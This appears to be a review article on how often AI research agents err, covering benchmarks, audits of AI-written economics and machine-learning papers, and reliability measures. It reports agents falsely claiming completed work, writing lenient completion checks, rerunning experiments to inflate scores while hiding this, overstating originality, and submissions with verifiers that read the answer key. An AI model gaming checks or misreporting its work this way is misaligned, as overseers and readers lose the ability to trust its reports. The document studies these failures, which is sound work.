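The three agents that did best on the scientists' criteria were also the only ones with any paper that passed the integrity gate. Among the other six, performance on the science and performance on integrity are much less closely related. Claude Opus 5 met far more of the scientists' criteria than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but slightly fewer of the integrity criteria. Fable 5 came close to GPT-5.6 Sol on the science but fell far behind it on integrity. Doing research and describing it accurately therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

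Failures do not seem to build up simply because a run is longer. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.3 hours per paper and DeepSeek V4 Pro took 19.5, so longer runs had lower integrity scores overall. The relationship disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the problem.

### A judge that was also a contestant

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the best results. This is a concern because Goel and colleagues had found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves.

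Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions using the same instructions and criteria. OpenAI's agents again did best, failing 1.3% of the integrity criteria, compared with 8.1% for Anthropic's agents and 23.9% for the three open-weight agents, whose models anyone can download. Favouritism by the original judge is therefore unlikely to explain the lead of OpenAI's agents.

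The pass rate is less certain because the two judges disagreed. The Claude judge passed 12 of the 30 submissions on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed six. The Claude judge was most lenient with Anthropic's agents, although with so few submissions that difference could be due to chance. Nobody resolved the disagreements by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

*Into the Unknown* compared its grading with some human judgments. The scientists read anonymous papers by three of the agents and listed the major weaknesses they would raise as reviewers. The criteria covered 94% of these weaknesses, and the judge agreed with the scientist on 83% of the ones covered. But because the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it was better at revealing faults the judge had missed than faults it had wrongly found. It also covered only the papers, while most integrity criteria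 depend on the code and logs.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

People often describe results like these as fabrication. MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark of machine learning projects, reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to know whether agents in the newer benchmark had invented their unsupported numbers or taken real ones from the wrong place.

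Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and searched the agents' files for the source of each one. After they excluded numbers that were settings rather than results, 211 remained, of which 158 came from the right source. For 47 of the other 53, the same value appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The remaining six had no source in the files. The sample had a higher share of easily traced numbers than a typical paper would. After correcting for this, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values taken from the wrong place in the files. In the papers they kept back for a final test, about three in ten reported numbers lacked proper support.

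One agent reported an accuracy score for its new method that belonged to the baseline, the older method it was meant to beat. Another gave the result of a single run as the average of three. In a third case, an agent reported the standard deviation from a different experiment as the error of the new method.

The 81% could still include some inventions, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the files. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, and the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Only a few matches were that implausible. Some of the six numbers without a source may not be inventions either, because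 they may have come from earlier literature or from calculations that the agent never saved. Mix-ups probably outnumber inventions, but the exact share is uncertain.

Mixing up results can mislead readers as much as inventing them. For example, crediting the new method with the baseline's score can reverse a paper's main comparison. The distinction still matters for prevention, because software that copies each number directly from the results file into the paper would stop most mix-ups.

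Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for the source of each number in a paper, and ran it on 99 submissions. On average, it confirmed 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. The program confirms only about a third of the numbers that have proper support, so these percentages are not accuracy rates. But it was just as likely to confirm a supported number from GPT-5.6 Sol as from the other agents, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in the papers.

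Claude Opus 5.5 is an exception, as it met 90% of the integrity criteria but the program confirmed only 14% of its numbers. The AI judge applied only two or three criteria about tracing numbers to each submission, so Opus 5.5 may have reported its headline results correctly and the rest less carefully. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra also had fewer opportunities for error, because the four of its papers that the program checked contained an average of 28 numbers each, compared with 236 in Claude Opus 5's.

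### Work reported as finished

In half of the submissions to *Into the Unknown*, the agent falsely claimed to have completed some of the work. The benchmark's researchers read the full records of 64 runs to find out how this happened. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. It had treated a narrow check as proof that the whole task was done, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

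Claude Fable 5 left out four planned runs, then wrote a completion check that could not detect the omission. It had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The completion check took its list of experiments from the launch program instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent kept relying on this result in its later reviews.

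Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a count of 849 failed agent runs that shows the same habit. In 641 of them (76%), the agent reported that it had finished. But a user needs to know how often a completion report is false, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent always reports completion when it succeeds and does so in 76% of its failures. If it succeeds in half of its runs, 43% of its completion reports are false. If it succeeds in 90% of them, only about 8% are false. A more capable agent would therefore deserve more trust when it reports that it has finished, even if it falsely reported completion in the same share of its failures.

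### Two papers that the experts rejected

A paper can describe the work accurately and still be poor research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested how well agents could research the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control those personas. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for analysing tables can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate computing budget. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

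The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its methods "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The agent had picked the personality traits by hand and used a small training set, and one of its measures may have been circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

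These are method and interpretation errors, and the agents' records show how they arose. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after tests that were too small or relied on artificial data. Both agents repeatedly sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different design.

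More computing power would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another test of complete projects, also concluded that computing power was not the bottleneck. It warned against relying solely on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewing tool. The agents working on the two NeurIPS questions had also used this tool, and both gave too much weight to its recommendations to accept early drafts that other AI reviewers criticised.

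The researchers found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented its experiments. Both agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) misreported a result. The main agent had been told to check its helpers' work and caught the error each time.

This seems to conflict with *Into the Unknown*, where the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity gate on all 15 problems. The results probably differ partly because the papers applied different standards. An agent that writes "ten runs" after doing nine fails the gate, but someone looking for deception could reasonably ignore the discrepancy. The instruction to double-check may also have helped. Two papers are too few to establish how often an agent misreports its work.

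The study's main weakness is its small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. But they were confident in their verdicts, and their criticisms were specific enough for other experts to check. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, the agent again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

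### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI set agents a problem that human researchers had recently solved. Each agent had to invent a way of training a language model that would beat a strong existing method. The agents' methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper describing this technique. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

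On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from reruns that the task did not allow. After adjusting for both, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

A model can fall short without making an error. Epoch AI also chose a human method that had already succeeded, and most human teams given the same budget might have failed too. The same caution applies to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), an article about a benchmark on which five models all fell below the target on 25 machine learning challenges.

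The errors were in how the agents described their work. Both repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be on average about 1.5 points above the method's true level, which can easily look like progress. Both agents had recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

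Both write-ups also presented their methods as more original than they were. They described in detail techniques that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the agents had drawn on, though Owen and Bye point out that the text was not directly untrue. Checking each number against the logs might not have revealed a problem, because the selected scores came from real runs.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did no better at describing their work. Both had probably seen the human method during training, so the test no longer measured whether they could invent a method themselves. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but did not mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, gave up after several failed experiments, and then claimed that its main innovation was a change that contributed little to its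 score.

### Which kinds of error dominate

Reporting errors are the most common fault in these tests. Usually the paper doesn't match the work that was done, or it puts a real number in the wrong place. Fabrication seems to be rarer. When experts judged the research itself, they objected mainly to its method and interpretation, and those errors did more damage. For example, concluding that no signal can work because a few failed undermines a paper's main claim, while overstating the number of runs usually does not.

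Execution errors may be more common than these results suggest. Most integrity criteria compare a paper with its code and logs, so a bug can go undetected if the paper accurately describes the faulty procedure. In the macular degeneration experiment, a paper that stated the agent's wrong boundary for the patient group would have matched the code and logs. The audits of AI-written papers from outside benchmarks, covered next, have the same limitation when they rely on comparing documents.

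Better reporting can also leave the harder problems unsolved. GPT-6 Astra's 15 submissions to *Into the Unknown* had no mismatches between paper and code, but none met the conditions the scientists had set.

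## Audits of papers written by AI

Benchmarks such as *Into the Unknown* give agents a few problems that scientists chose. Two projects in 2026 let agents write hundreds of papers and then checked the results. One produced economics papers, and the other ran a community of agents that reviewed one another's work and mostly studied language models.

### A thousand economics papers

The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), in which agents estimate the effects of taxes, subsidies, laws and other policies. The project generated 1,000 papers between January and April 2026. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, generates the research question, fetches real data from public sources, runs the analysis and drafts the paper. Eleven models from seven companies rank ideas, review drafts and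 audit code, and the agent revises the paper in response. Only AI systems have reviewed the finished papers. A catalogue entry, also titled *Project APE*, notes the project's warning that nobody should base policy on its output.

Having experts read all 1,000 papers would have cost too much, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an AI verifier. They first wrote a codebook of the errors that a policy evaluation can contain, then measured how many known errors different models found with it. *The Economist* reported the results for the 1,000 papers in November 2026, in an article that Cowen quotes. Every paper contained errors, and 842 contained severe ones, some of which invalidated a paper's headline result.

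None of the papers was flawless, which is unsurprising because Schwartz and colleagues flagged discrepancies in 78% of published economics articles with a narrower check. It is more worrying that 84% had a severe error, but that figure depends on how accurate the verifier is. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured a 99% detection rate for the best model using only papers with one known error each. Models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained several, as many APE papers probably do. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely leave unread.

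The count of 842 could be too low because of missed errors or too high because of false alarms. If severe flags fall on papers at random, with an average of *m* per paper, the share of papers with at least one is 1 − e⁻ᵐ, so 84% corresponds to about 1.85 flags per paper. If half of the flags were false, 60% of the papers would still contain a real severe error. The share would fall to 10% only if about 94% of the flags were false.

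### Why 84% and 10% are not comparable

The 10% figure comes from *The Economist*, which checked 100 economics papers with Refine, a firm that sells research verification. Refine chose the papers at random from those the top five journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper thoroughly, and a person then quickly checked it for serious errors. The check flagged about 42 issues per paper, most of them lesser problems of interpretation or mismatches between tables and text.

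*The Economist* warned that the two checks are not directly comparable. The gap between their results is too large to be due to chance, since a result of 10 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 18%, but the checks also differed in almost every other respect.

Refine and the APE verifier may miss different errors. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) cites an experiment by the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who gave Refine and three other AI systems four published theory papers with known errors. None of the systems found a true error without substantial human guidance. The sample was small, and Refine may have used better models in its later check of 100 papers, but it could still have missed grave errors in the theory papers among them. The APE verifier did not have to check theory papers, because all APE papers analyze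 data.

Only Refine's process included a human reviewer, who can remove false alarms such as those in the astrophysics audit that Durrett criticised. The first "error" on that audit's list was a 2015 paper's claim that its simulated galaxies matched observations. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey thought the claim perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and found that the AI's correction relied on a calibration that the field generally avoids. A reviewer who takes only a quick look can also dismiss a real error that would take hours to confirm.

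An audit without this human step can produce a far higher rate for papers written by people. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an audit in which two AI agents checked each of 138 papers and a third judged their findings. In 69% of the papers, the agents reported a problem serious enough to change a headline number. Someone chose these economists' work for scrutiny, so it does not represent economics research in general, and some of the agents' findings may be wrong. Still, the figure is much closer to APE's 84% than to Refine's 10%, even though people wrote the papers.

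The thresholds for "severe" and "grave" may also differ, and nobody has applied both labels to the same papers. If one checker counted a table that contradicts the text as severe and the other counted it as a lesser inconsistency, they would report different rates for identical papers.

The largest difference may be which papers each check covered. APE's verifier examined everything the system had produced, while the top five journals reject most submissions. The papers they publish are some of the best human work and have been through years of comments and revision. Some of the economists who wrote them probably also used AI to check their drafts.

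Together, these differences could produce the whole gap even if human and AI manuscripts had grave errors equally often. Suppose half of the APE verifier's severe flags are false alarms, and half of the remainder would not meet Refine's standard for a grave error. The share of APE papers with a grave error then falls from 84% to 37%. Now suppose 37% of human manuscripts also have a grave error, and that the journals accept 10% of sound manuscripts but only 2% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 manuscripts, they would accept 63 sound papers and about seven flawed ones, so about one in ten accepted papers would have a grave error.

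Those assumptions probably favor APE too much. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that human reviewers miss most of the errors that researchers plant in manuscripts, so journals may not be five times as likely to accept a sound manuscript as a flawed one. The APE papers of early 2026 were therefore probably less reliable than papers in the top journals, but by an unknown amount. It is still unclear whether they were less reliable than an ordinary economist's working paper, or how much better the models released since Opus 4.6 would do.

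### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare papers of the same type at the same stage. For APE, the best match would be human-written policy evaluations that also use public data, in their first submitted versions. The sample would have to include manuscripts that journals later rejected. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) makes a similar suggestion, because the models learned from economic writing of all qualities, not just from leading journals.

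One verifier, ideally from a different model family than the AI authors, would then check both groups with the same codebook and the same access to code and data. Experts who did not know which papers were AI-written would review the errors it flagged as severe and some of the papers it passed. The organisers could also plant errors in both groups to measure how many the verifier missed in each.

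A test like this could be done with 100 papers in each group. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, the measured difference would be about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. Checking every flag would be impractical, because at Refine's rate 200 papers would produce more than 8,000 of them. Experts could instead check all the severe flags and a sample of the rest.

### Crowded and sparse fields

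APE runs a tournament in which the AI model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compares human and AI papers two at a time and picks the better one, but does not count their errors. Zampa collected the Elo ratings of 981 AI papers and 41 human papers. The human papers averaged 1743 and the AI papers 1263. A gap of 480 points means that a typical human paper would be picked over a typical AI paper about 94% of the time.

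Errors may account for only part of this gap. The judge penalises weak methods and failed checks, but it also rewards novel questions. *The Economist* mentions another comparison in which APE papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas, not their execution. Some of the human papers might also have been in the judge's training data.

To find out where the AI papers did better, Zampa compared each paper's abstract with about 1.67 million other economics abstracts. A paper scored high on "literature support" if the 100 abstracts closest to its own were very similar to it, which suggests a crowded field. Among AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in literature support was associated with 45 more Elo points, enough to raise a paper's chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to about 56%. Among human papers, the same increase was associated with only 11 more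 points, a difference that could easily have been chance.

Agents may do better work when they can follow many existing examples, or the AI judge may prefer familiar topics. Zampa thinks the judge's preference cannot fully explain the result, because a judge with that preference should also have favoured human papers in crowded fields. But with only 41 human papers, the plausible range for their increase is −34 to 56 points, which includes the 45-point increase for AI papers. A direct test of the difference between the groups was statistically significant on only one of the tournament's two rating scales.

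If agents are weaker in fields with little prior research, an error rate measured on well-studied topics would underestimate the rate on new ones. Reviewers would also have fewer earlier papers to compare with an agent's result on a new topic. Zampa's ratings cannot confirm that agents make more errors in these fields, because the ratings measure overall quality.

### A society of 936 agents

The agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026) constantly discussed their work with one another, unlike APE's agents. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint platform alphaXiv led the study, and Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies with code and data. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds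 of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments used fairly small open-weight language models, so that other agents could check a result by running the code.

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents caught mistakes in their own claims and publicly corrected them before publication, often within hours of announcing a result. They made 32 corrections in all. This is encouraging, but the number of corrections does not show how many errors the agents missed. An agent might issue many corrections because it checks carefully or because it makes a lot of mistakes.

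The agents also had less reason to exaggerate. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. The agents reported support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of studies, whereas about 90% of outcomes in Tyner and colleagues' sample of human papers were statistically significant. These figures measure different things, but the agents seem to have been far more willing than humans to report that an idea had failed.

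The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. When agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Most submissions to *Into the Unknown* had failed on this point. The ledger may explain much of the improvement, since it makes it harder to copy a number from the wrong experiment. The audits were also easier to pass because they covered only headline findings. They started from saved output, so they could not detect bugs in the code that produced it.

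### Referees with and without the code

An agent that read the code did find bugs and leaks of that kind. In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. While the referees were stopped for lack of money, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes.

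In the first submission, a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In the second, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. The third used a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

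Recomputing the results from saved files could easily have missed all four problems. If a script replaces failures with correct answers, for example, the score recalculated from its output file still matches the paper. The perfect record in the audits is therefore good evidence that the agents copied their headline numbers accurately, but weak evidence that the experiments worked.

Referees who read only the text did poorly. The journal compared their reviews of 16 flawed drafts with their reviews of corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If half of all submissions hid the flaw, an objection would raise the chance that a given submission did so from 50% to only 52%.

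Testing the referees' criticisms made them much more useful. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the data the agents had deposited. The tests overturned the paper's headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). An editor who ignored the minor criticisms would have missed about a quarter of those that overturned a headline conclusion.

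These results also suggest that many of the conclusions were wrong even though the numbers matched the files. They do not give an error rate per paper, because several criticisms may have overturned the same conclusion. The referees may also have missed other problems, since many of the agents ran on the same model families and tended to overlook the same things.

### Null results and overclaiming

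The agents were worst at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result (about 375), they treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. If each abstract belongs to a different study, 40% of the studies in the collection contain this mistake.

The damage the mistake does depends on how likely the experiment is to detect a real effect. Suppose half of the effects that agents look for are real, and each experiment has a 40% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. About 39% of the null results would then come from experiments that missed a real effect. If the experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, that share would fall to 5%. An agent that ran large experiments could therefore make the mistake and still usually be right.

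Human researchers also mistake null results for proof that no effect exists, so a comparison would require the same count for human abstracts. The agents' willingness to publish negative results made the mistake more important. A literature full of null results has fewer false discoveries, but if most of its authors treat those results as proof, it may discourage other researchers from pursuing real effects.

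The journal flagged overclaiming of some kind in about three-quarters of its submissions. Agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one case, an agent exceeded a service's usage limit, causing thousands of requests to fail, and plotted the failures as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The number of failures may have been accurate, in which case checking the plot against the output file would not have revealed the mistake.

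### The comparison with human preprints

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the AI agents had produced more rigorous research than humans. The comparison covered 202 agent studies and matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the full texts without author details and rated them on ten-point scales.

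| Quality rated | Agent studies' lead over human preprints, in points |
|---|---|
| How well the claims fit the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replicating results. Maier reports that papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, though the difference was not statistically significant. The laboratories used the same kinds of model, so the pipeline is a plausible reason the first did much better, but they also differed in their topics and in how long they had been running. Either way, the result is better evidence for a particular way of organising agents than for a general advantage of AI over people.

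The ratings also came from judges that read only the text. They could not see whether a script had overwritten its failures, so a high score for rigour means that the paper described its experiments well. In the study's own tests, all 21 text-only judge configurations failed a simple sanity check against text with its words scrambled, which is a reason to distrust such judges.

The agents scored two points higher than human preprints for fitting their claims to the evidence, which is also odd, because their own journal had flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Human preprints may overclaim even more, or the Gemini models may have given credit for frequent caveats, even in papers that drew the wrong conclusion from a null result. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

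The human papers were often more ambitious, which makes error rates per paper harder to compare. Ahmad, Schmidgall and their colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers from leading conferences, all on continual learning, the problem of training a model on new material without losing what it has already learned. Ninety per cent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, and 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method. The figures for the agent studies were 20% and 11%. Most of the agents instead diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves, so they had fewer chances to make the mistakes that come with claiming an improvement, such as choosing a weak method for comparison or reporting only the best of several runs.

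## Whether errors fall from one model generation to the next

Many of these papers used models that are already out of date. APE, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. An old error rate is still useful if researchers can estimate how much a better model would change it. To do that, they need to give different models the same tasks and mark the results the same way, which few studies of AI in research have done.

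### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks for the company's staff without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

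Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

An agent counted as successful if it completed the task without anyone stepping in. Both the success rates and the task lengths are estimates. In its September report, which used an earlier version of the method, OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, according to The Rundown AI. This can raise the reported success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the chart shows 50%, although only 40% of all the tasks clearly succeeded. The uncertain cases also matter most for undetected errors, because nobody could tell whether the work was right.

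OpenAI cautioned that the rise may partly reflect changes in what its researchers assigned to agents between March and October. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, the agents improved less than the figures suggest.

The 54% of shorter tasks that agents did not complete alone in October is not an error rate either, because it includes tasks on which a person noticed a problem and helped. Those problems took time but may not have left a mistake in the research. Undetected errors are more likely to be among the apparent successes. If, for example, one in ten apparent successes contained a mistake that nobody noticed, 100 tasks would produce about two such mistakes at a success rate of 23% and nearly five at 46%. The share of apparent successes with a hidden mistake would have to halve to keep that number constant, and success rates don't measure that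 share.

Hidden mistakes may be a bigger problem in the work that agents do best. Faulty serving code often crashes or runs slowly, so somebody notices. But an agent that overlooks a fault in a training run will report that the run is fine, and the researcher may have no reason to check.

### Task length at two levels of reliability

METR keeps its tasks fixed, so its results are better suited to comparing models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task on which the model should succeed half the time. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating success to task length. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, at which the model should succeed four times in five. Human reviewers check runs that look like cheating before METR finalises the scores.

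The gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons widened in 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's results for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated that model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
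|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

From o3 to Opus 4.5, the length of task that a model could complete half the time (its 50% horizon) tripled, while the length it could complete 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) grew by about a third. Users who needed the higher success rate therefore gained little. These estimates are approximate because METR later enlarged its task set and corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends overall, so the difference in growth may have been temporary.

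Newer models can complete much longer tasks. METR had considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results and added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that means 50% success on 40-hour tasks, and the 50% horizon is still 4.6 to 10.7 times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be roughly four to nine hours.

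METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If the automatic grader wrongly rejects correct work on two tasks in 100, even a perfect agent scores 98%.

OpenAI's internal success rates imply much shorter horizons. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two March rates, reaches 50% at about 50 minutes and 80% at about 13 minutes. The October rates give about 2.2 hours and 16 minutes, so the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only about three minutes. These estimates are rough because they use only two points for each month and extend the curve well beyond them.

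A separate estimate was close to it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam's figures imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons Naam projected from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones.

Much of that difference probably comes from the tasks. METR's are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas a task inside a company may depend on undocumented decisions or turn out to be impossible. People would also have a short 80% horizon, because in the METR data that Ord analysed they completed only about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. A short 80% horizon for agents therefore does not show that they do worse than people.

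Automatic grading can also count flawed work as a success. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is graded as a whole rather than by automatic tests, so some of the work that passed the tests had faults they did not catch. If those faults have not become rarer, part of the growth in time horizons comes from work that a careful reviewer would send back.

### Accuracy and consistency

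*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that accuracy has improved faster than consistency. The Princeton study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve searching the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model did every task five times.

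Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. This inconsistency matters more when nobody checks the output. An agent that always solves the same 80% of its tasks has the same accuracy as one that has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt. But a user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent. The second could fail on any task, and has only about a 33% chance of solving the same task five times in a row.

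The measure of consistency makes progress look slower than it is. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of runs, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that fails every time scores 1, the same as one that succeeds every time. If an older model fails all five runs of a task and a newer one succeeds in four, accuracy rises from 0% to 80%, but consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. Errors can therefore fall sharply while consistency scores stay flat. Flat scores still show that the newer models have not become dependable on the tasks they have learned to do.

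Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. In research, two sound methods can lead to the same answer, so some of this variation is harmless. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also affected many models, although the latest ones were affected slightly less. Most models handled technical faults well, even when the researchers made one in five operations fail.

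The study found clearer progress in calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate. A calibrated model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. But calibration does not help anyone find the errors if the model gives the same figure for every task. Its confidence also has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. This ability, called discrimination, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A researcher who checked only the answers a model was unsure about would still miss many mistakes.

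Newer models also committed fewer rule violations in the airline tasks, such as changing a booking without authorisation. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. These are not research tasks, and the sample of 26 is small. The researchers started with 50 tasks but removed 24 that contained errors such as wrong answer keys. The models' calibration looked better after the removal, because the faulty keys had marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

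### Random and systematic errors

Errors that vary from run to run are easier to detect than errors that repeat. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether models' errors become more random as models grow larger and reason for longer. They used a standard statistical formula in which average squared error equals squared bias plus variance. Bias is the difference between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another.

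For example, suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second. Rerunning the second model would soon reveal a problem because its answers would differ, but rerunning the first would not, because it would answer 12 every time.

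Hägele and colleagues found that, on every task they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and taking actions. The effect of model size differed between experiments. They conclude that making models larger is unlikely, by itself, to eliminate random errors.

Incoherence, the share of a model's error that is random, can rise even when the amount of random error does not. If the total error falls from 20 to 10 while the random share rises from 30% to 60%, the random part stays at 6 and the systematic part falls from 14 to 4. The newer model is better, and a second run would reveal a larger share of its remaining error, because random errors vary between runs.

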